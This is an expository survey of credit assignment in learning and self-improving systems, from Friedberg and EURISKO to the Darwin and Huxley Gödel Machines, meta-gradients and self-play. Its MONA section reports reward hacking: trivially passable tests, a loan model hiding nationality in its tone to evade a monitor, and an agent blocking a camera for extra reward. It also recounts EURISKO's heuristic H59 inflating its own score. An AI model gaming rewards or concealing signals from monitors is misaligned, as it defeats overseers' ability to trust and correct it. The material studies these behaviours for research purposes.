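Poor diagnoses of single failures can still be useful when added together. When Zhang and colleagues totaled GPT-4o's diagnoses for the hand-designed team, every method identified the agent that the experts blamed most often. A developer could use this to decide which agent to improve first. A system that has to learn from a single failure can't combine diagnoses this way, and Minsky expected reflection to help most in that case.

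### MONA

The methods so far try to return credit to the decisions that earned it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is designed to prevent this. The concern is *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some reward hacks take several steps, with an early step setting up a later one, and the overseer (the person or model that judges the system) may see nothing wrong with either.

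Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action $a$ in situation $s_i$ that maximises the expected return:

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\right]$$

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the second term with the overseer's opinion:

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. A step is usually a whole turn, such as writing a set of tests. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. If it sets up a hack that earns reward in a later step, that reward doesn't count towards the earlier step.

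The researchers tested this in three small environments. In the first, a language model writes tests for a piece of code and then writes the code. The overseer rewards tests for being correct but doesn't check how much they cover. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing the tests also went to the step that wrote them, and the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, for example because they all had the same correct output. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. The ordinary version assigned credit correctly, since the easy tests did cause the later reward, but the reward was wrong.

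In the second, a model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality didn't detect this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its performance. The monitor's penalty probably didn't cause the hiding, because the model still hid nationality in one run where the researchers rewarded mentions of it by mistake.

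The third was a grid on which an agent pushes a box into a hole in view of a camera. The episode should end after one box, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second and collect two rewards. A fully short-sighted agent never learned to block the camera. Agents that took more future steps into account blocked it more often.

MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on what happens next. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the result when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The model again learned to signal nationality, this time to the copy. Many methods for crediting single steps, including process reward models that learn from sampled continuations, therefore can't supply MONA's approval, because they judge a step by its results.

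The method also does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step, such as code that hard-codes the expected test answers. The system still has an incentive to make its actions look better to the overseer than they are.

MONA's main drawback is that the system can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts took for a mistake until they saw how the game went. A player trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In the grid experiment, when noise made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent also had to look further ahead to complete the task reliably, which brought it closer to the horizon at which it started to block the camera. The researchers don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacks people could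 usually detect and correct, and they didn't measure how much it would reduce performance on realistic tasks.

This drawback could be especially serious for a system that improves its own way of learning, because the benefits of such changes come late. Under MONA, those benefits would never count towards the decision that produced them, so the system could improve only as fast as its overseer could predict which changes would help.

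## Crediting the changes a system makes to itself

When a learning system changes its own code, rules or weights, the change improves results only through the work the system does afterwards, including any further changes it makes. Suppose a coding agent solves 40% of a set of test problems, and each change it makes to its own code adds one percentage point. It then adds a log of its failed experiments. The log leaves the score at 40% but helps the agent choose better changes, so each of the next ten adds three points. The agent reaches 70%, instead of the 50% it would have reached without the log. The log deserves credit for those 20 points, but a test on the day the agent added it would have shown no gain.

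That credit also depends on how many changes follow. With $n$ further changes the log is worth $2n$ points, so it is worth nothing if the agent stops there. Measuring its value by experiment would take two lines of development, one with the log and one without, and twenty further changes in all.

Averaging over many repetitions helps less with a system's changes to itself than with ordinary actions. An agent that adds a log of failed experiments, for example, does so only once, and it is already a slightly different system when it makes its next change.

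### Friedberg's program-writing machine

Minsky's example of failed credit assignment was Richard Friedberg's machine of the late 1950s, which was meant to learn to write 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer. One task was to compute the AND of two bits and put the result in a given place. The machine generated a program at random, ran it and checked whether it worked. Each success made the instructions in that program more likely to appear in the same positions in later programs. According to Minsky, the machine learned some extremely simple tasks but took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have.

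A learner can do worse than chance if it changes only one instruction at a time, because it then spends most of its trials on near-copies of programs that have already failed. Friedberg's group partly blamed this for the failure of its machine. Minsky called the underlying difficulty the "mesa phenomenon". On hard problems, a small change usually makes either no difference or a very large one, so the learner has little to guide its search. After the group revised the machine and gave it some useful instructions to start with, it did only a little worse than chance. The group took this as a sign that rewarding instructions could work, but Minsky thought the revisions had merely made the search more random, which would bring any bad learner closer to chance.

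His own diagnosis was that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines. A small example shows why single instructions are the wrong unit. Suppose a program has two instructions, the first either A or C and the second either B or D, and only A with B and C with D work. If the machine tries all four combinations equally often, half of the programs containing any given instruction work. All four instructions therefore get the same credit until chance favours one, although a list of the successful programs would show the two pairs immediately.

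Friedberg's group had some success when it broke a problem into parts and solved them one after another, without rewarding any instructions. This fits Minsky's diagnosis, but also the explanation that the steps had been too small, since solving a whole part at once is a larger step.

### Worth scores in AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat's program AM, from the 1970s, worked with much larger units than machine instructions. It started with concepts from set theory and 243 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, and used them to invent new mathematical concepts, including those of arithmetic. AM eventually stopped producing good ideas, apparently because it couldn't invent new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a successor that could invent heuristics. EURISKO stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, so its heuristics could examine and modify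 one another.

Every concept and heuristic in EURISKO had a worth score between 0 and 1,000. The score reflected how useful the item had been to the program, including how much computer time it had wasted and how many of the modifications made to it had proved useful. Items that belonged to the subject EURISKO was working on also had a second score for their value in that subject. When EURISKO designed fleets for a war game set in space, it lowered the value of energy guns from 500 to 100 because ships that carried them kept losing simulated battles.

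After a battle, EURISKO listed the differences between the two fleets and generated many rules, any one of which would have favoured the winner's design. It checked these rules against its records of past battles. If several survived, it designed new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and ran battles between them. This is a proper experiment, and much better than giving all the differences equal credit. It still went wrong sometimes. Energy guns failed mainly because ships could carry enough armour to stop them, but the rule EURISKO produced was that a weapon that can't hit at all at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this was a good rule, though it missed the main problem.

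EURISKO applied similar reasoning to its own rules. It once generalised a heuristic by replacing an AND in its conditions with an OR. The new version's conditions were met much more often, but the heuristic was never actually relevant. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and another prohibited any change to the main connective. Most of these were bound to be wrong or too extreme, so EURISKO gave each only some chance of being followed and kept detailed records of the results. The first of them and a variant of another became permanent.

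Lenat estimated that testing a rule takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the rule may have to produce a dozen concepts before anyone can judge it. If the same factor applies one level up, testing a rule for making rules takes about a hundred times as much effort as testing a concept.

One early heuristic that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, and Lenat could not see why at first. When he monitored it, he found that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. In the bucket brigade, the strength H59 gained would have had to come from another rule, but in EURISKO one heuristic's worth could rise without another's falling. This kind of cheating was hard to prevent because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code and could have altered any safeguard written there. Lenat finally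 put a small amount of code where the rest of the system could not modify it.

EURISKO's fleets won a national tournament of the war game in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers had changed the rules. In 1981 most opponents brought about 20 large ships, and EURISKO brought 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, Lenat had gone through the results, removing heuristics he thought bad and rewarding those he liked, so he did some of the credit assignment himself. He divided the credit for the win 60/40 between himself and the program, and added that neither could have won alone. If neither could have, each has a difference reward equal to the whole win, and the Shapley value would divide it 50/50. The 60/40 figure is therefore a judgement about effort or ideas, and it doesn't show how far EURISKO would have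 got without Lenat's pruning.

Lenat attributed the limits of both programs to how they represented knowledge. AM defined each concept with a short piece of LISP code. Because LISP is so close to mathematics, small changes to the code often produced meaningful new concepts. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a sensible, more general concept. As the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the share of useful results fell. Heuristics that modified heuristics produced terrible results from the start, because the conditions and actions they had to change could each fill over a page. Lenat gradually split this code into many small labelled pieces, reducing the average length from 60 lines to 3, and good heuristics began to appear again.

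The best evidence in the paper for Lenat's explanation is that progress resumed after the representation was improved. But the work took six years, during which much else changed, and Lenat gives no success rates for heuristics before and after. The recovery also doesn't show that credit assignment was unimportant, because short pieces with a known purpose make credit assignment easier too. If a change to a three-line condition makes a rule worse, the program can narrow down where the fault is, whereas the fault could be anywhere in a page of code.

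### The success-story algorithm

EURISKO judged a rule by its direct results and by experiments with it. In the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber and his colleagues developed the *success-story algorithm*, which needs no experiments and can credit a change for the later changes it makes possible. At certain checkpoints, the system undoes changes that were not followed by a higher long-term rate of reward (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, 2026).

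The system keeps its modifications on a stack, with the most recent on top, together with the time of each and the code it replaced. Let $R(t)$ be all the reward received up to time $t$, and let $v_1, v_2, \dots, v_k$ be the times of the modifications still in force. At a checkpoint, the system requires

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(v_1)}{t-v_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(v_k)}{t-v_k}$$

The average reward per hour since each modification must be higher than the average since the one before it, and the average since the first must be higher than the average over the system's whole life. If either condition fails, the system removes the most recent remaining modification, restores the code it replaced and checks again.

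Suppose a system makes modification A at hour 100, B at hour 200 and C at hour 300, and reaches a checkpoint at hour 400. Here are two possible histories:

| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in hours 0–100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward in hours 100–200, after A | 200 | 200 |
| Reward in hours 200–300, after B | 400 | 100 |
| Reward in hours 300–400, after C | 300 | 600 |
| Average per hour, whole life | 2.5 | 2.5 |
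| Average per hour since A | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Average per hour since B | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average per hour since C | 3.0 | 6.0 |

In history 1, the average since C is lower than the average since B, so the system undoes C. The remaining averages rise from 2.5 to 3.0 to 3.5, so it keeps A and B. In history 2, the system keeps all three modifications, even though reward fell from 2 to 1 per hour after B. If B prepared for C, like the log of failed experiments, the system is right to keep it, but would have undone it if it had tested only B's immediate effect.

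But the decision depends on when the checkpoint occurs. If history 2 had included a checkpoint at hour 300, the average since B would have been 1.0, compared with 1.5 since A. The system would have undone B and might never have made C.

The algorithm assumes that a modification caused the change in reward that followed it, either directly or through later modifications. In history 2, B might simply have been harmful, and C might have worked even better without it. The algorithm can't tell, because it never observes C without B. It also can't tell an improvement in the system from an improvement in its circumstances. Suppose the reward rate rises steadily whatever the system does, so that it equals $ct$ at time $t$ for some constant $c$. The average rate since time $v$ is then

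$$\frac{c\,(t^2 - v^2)/2}{t - v} = \frac{c\,(t+v)}{2}$$

which is higher for later values of $v$. Every modification that leaves this trend alone passes the test, and so does one that does slight harm. If circumstances steadily get worse, the system undoes everything.

A lucky run of reward does less lasting damage, because later checkpoints test the surviving modifications again on a longer record. The method also counts the time that the system spends modifying itself, so taking too long to find a change counts against that change. It also works for a system that can't repeat its past. But undoing a modification restores only the code, so if C deleted a customer's files, they stay deleted.

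### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, proposed in 2003, does not wait for evidence that a change helps. It searches for mathematical proofs about its own code and makes a change only when it has proved that the change will increase its expected utility, a number that measures how well it achieves its goal. The proof must account for everything that follows, including later self-modifications and the time the machine could have spent earning reward instead of looking for proofs. If the machine could prove that the log of failed experiments would help, the log would get full credit before it had produced anything.

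The Gödel machine can rewrite even the part of itself that searches for proofs, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out, but it still needs initial axioms that describe its hardware, environment and goal. A proof that a change is beneficial is only as reliable as these axioms, so the machine is an extreme example of Demski's claim that credit assignment requires a model. Its conclusions follow with certainty from the axioms, but someone has to supply them. The success-story algorithm needs almost no assumptions about the world, although this leaves it unreliable at identifying causes.

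No known theory would let a system built on a language model prove that a change to itself will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that might benefit from an extra tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how the agent's language model was trained, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. The agent can instead try the tool and count how many problems it solves.

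### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a fixed language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system selects an agent as the parent. The parent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy then attempts problems from a coding benchmark. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive of all the working agents. Only about half of the new agents met this condition.

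The archive never discards a working agent, even one that scores lower than its parent. Agents with high scores and few offspring are the most likely to become parents, but every agent has some chance of being chosen. If a change turns out to be bad, the machine can branch from an agent that predates it instead of undoing the change.

Zhang and colleagues ran it for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python software, and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of problems, compared with 20.0% for the original. It had better editing tools, and it made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best. The run took about two weeks. The table compares the full system with three restricted versions:

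| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, one bad change made every later improvement harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have cut off this line of development. The fourth row is the most directly relevant to self-improvement. When the original agent made all the changes, the gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the modified agents had become better at modifying agents. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, and its scores averaged 40.7%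 with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, much smaller than its lead over the restricted versions.

The causal evidence here is much better than in the success-story algorithm. The benchmark problems start afresh for every agent, so a rising trend in the environment can't make the latest change look better than it is, and each agent can be compared with its parent. The main difficulty is noise, because most agents attempt no more than 60 problems. If two agents each solve about half of their problems, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about nine points. For a real difference of two points to be twice the standard error, each agent would have to attempt about 5,000 problems. Giving both agents the same problems reduces this number, but small improvements remain hard to detect.

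The score also reflects the whole agent, including all the changes it has inherited, and its language model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the best SWE-bench agent's model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent solved 59.5% of problems, compared with 19.0% for the original agent using the same model. When they gave the best Polyglot agent that model, it scored 36.8%, compared with 35.6% for the original agent. They took both results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models. But the Polyglot difference is only about three problems out of 225, so those gains may have depended largely on the model used in the original run.

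### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine selects parents mainly by their present scores. Its designers acknowledged the assumption behind this, which is that an agent that is better at coding problems is also better at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which appeared in October 2025, came from a test of that assumption. Wang and colleagues define an agent's *clade* as the agent and all its descendants, a term from biology, and its *clade metaproductivity* as the score it can expect from the best member of its clade when the search ends:

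$$\mathrm{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

Here $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ at the end of the search, and $U(a')$ is the share of problems that agent $a'$ solves. This is a value function for self-modification. It would credit the log of failed experiments with its 20 points, provided that ten more changes follow.

Nobody knows this quantity in advance, so the machine estimates it by pooling all the results in the clade so far:

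$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{problems solved by the clade}}{\text{problems attempted by the clade}}$$

Suppose agent P solves 6 problems out of 10, and its two children solve 4 and 5. Agent Q solves only 4, but its children solve 7 and 8. P scores higher than Q, but P's clade (P and its descendants) solves 15 out of 30 while Q's solves 19, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to modify Q. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from the range that fits the clade's results, then modifies the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few results has a wide range, so it is sometimes chosen over agents with higher estimates.

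After each test, the machine also decides whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one. It creates one when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, so it has about 55 agents after 800 tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead runs a whole batch of tests on each new working agent, even if the agent fails the first nine.

Wang and colleagues measured how well each method's ratings of agents predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. The methods included SICA, a self-improving coding agent that, like the third version in the table above, builds on its best-scoring version. A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none. The weighted figures give more weight to estimates based on more tests.

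| Method | SWE-bench subset, weighted | SWE-bench subset, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

To keep the comparison fair, the pooled estimate excludes the agent's own results and those from the branch containing its best descendant. An agent's present score predicts its descendants' success only weakly. The advantage of pooling ranges from 0.07 to 0.5, depending on the benchmark and the weighting, and it comes from agents that already have descendants. A new agent has none, so the machine has to rate it by its own score, and the value of a preparatory change shows up in the estimate only after a later change has made use of it.

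Each method then had 800 tests in which to improve the same original agent:

| Method | SWE-bench subset | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | failed before the end | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on the 60-problem SWE-bench subset is only two problems. The saving in processor time is larger and more convincing, but some of it comes from running tests and modifications in parallel, which is unrelated to credit assignment. In a longer run of 8,000 tests on all 500 problems, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The same agent improved from 34.8% to 40.1% on problems from a related benchmark that the machine had not used, so roughly two thirds of the gain carried over.

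Wang and colleagues also proved that a system that knew every agent's true clade metaproductivity could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that each modification uses one unit of a fixed budget, and that proofs use none of it. The original Gödel machine had a single run that it couldn't repeat, and its proofs used up resources. The theorem shows what a self-improving system needs to know, but the system still has to solve the credit assignment problem to find this out.

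Pooling results over a clade also gives every ancestor of a good agent some credit, whether or not its own change helped. The Huxley-Gödel Machine resembles the success-story algorithm in this respect, but it has the advantage of a branching tree. If an ancestor's change was useless, lines that branched off just before it should do equally well, and the estimates will eventually show this if the machine explores those lines enough.

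### Finding the fault before making the change

These methods decide which agent to modify, but the agent still has to work out what to fix, usually from the record of a single failed attempt. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search and gives the agent a second record to compare with the first. This record may come from the same agent working on another problem, which can reveal a recurring weakness. It may also come from an agent in another lineage working on the same problem, which can show what the failing agent should have done.

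Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple model. Suppose a problem requires five abilities and the agent fails because it lacks one of them. From this failure alone, a guess at the missing ability is right one time in five. If the agent also fails a second problem that shares only two of those abilities, and the same defect caused both failures, the guess is right half of the time. But if the failures had different causes, the comparison is misleading. Liu and colleagues set the size of the advantage by hand in their simulations, so the evidence that it exists comes from the experiments with real agents.

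With 200 tests and a language model of 35 billion weights, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised the score on 60 Polyglot problems from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised it to 77.9%. On SWE-bench, the Mendel machine raised the score from 68.3% to 78.3%, and the Huxley machine raised it to 73.3%. The runs took about 40 to 96 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, with little difference between the methods. The agents evolved on Polyglot were also tested on problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The original agent solved 16.7% of them, the Mendel agent 26.7% and the Huxley-Gödel agent 13.3%, so the Huxley-Gödel agent's improvement on Polyglot did not carry over.

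Both kinds of comparison seemed to matter on Polyglot. Without comparisons between problems the score was 79.7%, and without comparisons between agents it was 74.6%. The second score is lower than the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 77.9%, even though that machine makes neither kind of comparison. Either comparing problems helps only when agents are also compared, or scores vary by several points from run to run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs.

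Other successors have changed the test itself. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent gives an early signal on each Polyglot problem before the full test and evolves together with the coding agent. This shortens the wait for feedback but makes the credit depend on a reviewer that is itself changing. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes AIDE², which keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. Hiding the test makes it harder for a system to tailor its changes to the score, much as Lenat's protected code kept rules like H59 away from the scoring.

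### Crediting the part that makes the changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its close relatives can use coding scores to guide self-improvement because modifying an agent is itself a coding task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that this doesn't hold for other kinds of task. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, has not become better at rewriting its own code. The original machine also used a fixed, hand-written procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next change. The paper's new version, DGM-Hyperagents, combines the part that does the task and the part that makes the changes into one program that the system can edit in full. It did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot and also improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots, where the older machine struggled without customisation.

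During these runs, the system added a memory that lasts from one round to the next and a way to track its performance. To test whether such additions deserved credit, Zhang and colleagues moved evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and measured how well they could produce improved agents there. They then separately transferred the part of the agent that makes changes and the part that had learned the earlier tasks. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes changes. This is direct evidence that a system can improve its way of improving, because better performance on the old tasks could not have produced the gain. The experiments still used fixed sets of tasks and fixed language models, and the main ones did not let the system edit its tests or its rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say that the results do not yet establish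 improvement that speeds itself up.

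## Learning how to learn and what to learn from

DGM-Hyperagents can rewrite the part of itself that makes changes, but its language model's weights stay fixed. A system that also trains its own weights has to choose its training material and the update rule that turns experience into weight changes. It is hard to assign credit to either choice because, as Minsky noted about learning to learn, the benefit comes late. A good practice problem, for example, brings no reward itself, and its value can be measured only by how well the learner later does on other problems.

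### Meta-gradients

Many settings of an update rule are numbers, such as the discount factor $\gamma$, and the weights after an update depend smoothly on them. Backpropagation through the update can therefore assign credit to a setting by computing the derivative of the learner's later performance with respect to it, called a *meta-gradient*. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) used meta-gradients to adjust $\gamma$ and the bootstrapping parameter $\lambda$ while an agent was learning to play video games.

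In the inner step, the agent updates its weights $\theta$ from a stretch of experience $\tau$, using the settings $\eta$:

$$\theta' = \theta + f(\tau, \theta, \eta)$$

It then collects new experience with the updated weights, and $J'$ measures how well it does. The outer step moves the settings in the direction that would have made $J'$ higher:

$$\eta \leftarrow \eta + \beta\,\frac{\partial J'}{\partial \theta'}\,\frac{d\theta'}{d\eta}$$

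where $\beta$ is a step size. $J'$ uses a fixed discount of its own, which should reflect what the designer wants. Otherwise, an agent whose rewards were all negative could improve its score just by setting $\gamma$ to zero.

Suppose an action costs 1 now and brings a reward of 3 two steps later, while the alternative earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the discounted return is $-1 + 3\gamma^2 = -0.25$, so REINFORCE makes the action less likely, although it really earns 2. Let the policy have a single weight $\theta = 0$, which gives the action a probability of one half, and let the inner step size be 0.1. If the agent takes the action, the inner step gives

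$$\theta' = 0.1 \times (-0.25) \times 0.5 = -0.0125, \qquad \frac{d\theta'}{d\gamma} = 0.1 \times 6\gamma \times 0.5 = 0.15$$

where the factor 0.5 is the gradient of the action's log-probability. Without discounting, expected reward rises by about 0.5 for each unit of $\theta'$, so the meta-gradient is $0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.075$. An outer step with $\beta = 2$ raises $\gamma$ to 0.65. The discounted return of the same action is now $+0.27$, and the next inner step will make the action more likely.

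With this method, Xu and colleagues' agent set a new record for its time on a benchmark of 57 Atari games.

### Why a short calculation favours quick gains

A setting affects every later update, so an exact meta-gradient has to run back through the whole of training, which takes a lot of memory and computation. Xu and colleagues instead kept a running trace of the setting's recent effects, much like an eligibility trace. The simplest version, which they call greedy, counts only the immediate effect, and they thought this might often be enough. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) runs the calculation back through several updates. According to *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021), most work that tunes settings during a single run looks only one update ahead, though looking further can give better results.

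Cutting the calculation short can make a good setting look bad. Suppose a learner has to reduce the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x^2 + 0.001\,y^2\right)$$

and its gradient for $x$ includes random noise with a variance of 1. The learner quickly brings $x$ close to zero, but the noise keeps it jittering, and a higher learning rate makes the jitter worse. The slope for $y$ is very gentle, so progress there takes thousands of updates, and a higher learning rate speeds it up. If $y$ starts out contributing 1 to the loss and $x$ has already settled at a learning rate of 0.5, the average loss develops like this:

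| Updates | Learning rate 0.5 | Learning rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 5,000 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

An outer loop that evaluates learning rates after 100 updates will choose the lower rate, because a lower rate removes most of the jitter right away. After 1,000 updates, the higher rate gives much better results. The best schedule keeps the rate high for a long time and lowers it near the end.

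In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) analysed a noisy loss of this kind and then tuned learning rates for neural networks on standard datasets. With a horizon of 100 updates, typical of such work, the outer loop chose learning rates several orders of magnitude too small. This error is a bias, so collecting more data at the same horizon doesn't reduce it. A coding agent that added a log of failed experiments would face the same problem if its designers tested the change too soon.

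### A discovered learning algorithm

Tuning $\gamma$ leaves the rest of the update rule as people wrote it. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) used simple tasks such as grid worlds to learn an entire update rule, including what the agent should predict. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, scaled up this approach.

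In DiscoRL, a neural network called the meta-network replaces most of the hand-written update rule. Each agent outputs action probabilities, a conventional value estimate and a set of extra predictions with no assigned meaning. The meta-network reads the agent's outputs, actions and rewards, and produces targets for the action probabilities and the extra predictions. The agent then adjusts its weights to move these outputs towards their targets. At first, the meta-network and its targets are random. A large population of agents learns from it, each in its own environment, and a meta-gradient adjusts the meta-network to increase the agents' rewards. After discovery, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

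The extra predictions carried information about upcoming events, such as large rewards and moments when the policy would be uncertain, even though nobody had specified what the predictions should mean. The discovered rule therefore uses its own predictions about the future alongside the value estimate that people designed.

Oh and colleagues discovered a learning rule, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games. New agents that learned with it scored 13.86 on the same games, higher than with any earlier hand-designed rule, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where human play usually counts as 1. The rule's performance on benchmarks not used in discovery is more important. It worked well on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on other benchmarks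 with very different observations and actions. Disco103, discovered on a larger and more varied set of 103 environments, was stronger still.

Discovering these rules took a great deal of computation. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that Disco103 required 2,048 specialised processor cores for 60 hours, and Disco57 about 34 billion steps of experience. Gaspard also tested Disco103 under conditions very different from those of its discovery, with small networks and only 4 million steps per task. It scored lower than DQN, a standard hand-designed method, on four of the six tasks. A learned rule's performance may therefore depend on the kind of learner it was discovered with.

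Researchers can also easily credit such a rule with gains that came from something else. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, reversed the controls of a simple catching game partway through training. Disco103 appeared to recover much faster than DQN, leading by 0.52 on a summary score, but the two methods kept different amounts of old experience to train on. When Luo made these amounts equal, DQN led by 0.09. Another of Luo's experiments supports the rule. Disco103 carries a memory from one update to the next, which let agents learn the game when rewards were anywhere from a thousandth to a thousand times their usual size. When Luo kept erasing the memory, the agents failed with rewards in the smaller half of that range.

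Oh and colleagues still decided much of DiscoRL themselves. They chose the environments, which came with their own rewards, and the basic design, in which a meta-network sets targets and an agent moves towards them. They also specified the value estimate and designed the meta-gradient procedure, which stayed the same throughout discovery.

### Rewarding a proposer for difficulty

Minsky thought that a carefully graded series of problems could help a machine learn things that were too hard to learn directly. Training language models also requires well-chosen problems. *LILO* (Foster, Sims et al., 2025) proves that most existing methods, like GRPO, cannot learn from questions that a model always fails or always solves. As models improve, people therefore put much effort into producing new questions of suitable difficulty.

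Self-play can automate some of this work. A *proposer* writes problems and a *solver*, often a copy of the same model, trains on them. The proposer's reward often depends only on the share $s$ of the solver's attempts that succeed. For example, it might be $1-s$ when the solver succeeds on some attempts but not all.

Rewarding the proposer for problems that the solver gets right about half the time keeps them within the solver's reach but doesn't show which are worth learning. If the solver multiplies six-digit numbers correctly half the time, the proposer gets as much reward for endless multiplication problems as for varied geometry problems of equal difficulty. The solver's success rate on a vague question can also stay at 50% forever if it can only answer by luck. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that over long runs, proposers with such rewards drift towards artificially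 complicated problems that are useless for learning, and the solver stops improving.

Novelty would be no better as a goal. Every random string of digits is new, but practicing on one doesn't help a learner predict the next.

### SOAR

The proposer's reward can instead be the solver's progress on problems that matter. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, tested this with a method called SOAR. They took a language model with 3 billion weights and collected competition problems that it had failed in all of 128 attempts. One copy of the model, the teacher, wrote sets of 64 questions with answers. Another copy, the student, trained on a set for ten updates and then tried a sample of 64 hard problems. The teacher's reward for the set $X$ was

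$$R(X) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{student after training on } X) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{student before})$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the share of the hard problems that the student solved. The teacher never saw these problems. After each test, the student normally went back to its earlier weights. But when the teacher's recent average reward exceeded one percentage point, the student trained on the best set became the new starting point, so the teacher then had to help a better student.

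The reward is noisy because it is measured on 64 problems, so each extra solution raises it by 1.6 percentage points. SOAR therefore averages the reward over several students trained on the same set of questions. It gives every question in a set the same credit, whether or not that question helped, much like the equal shares that Minsky discussed.

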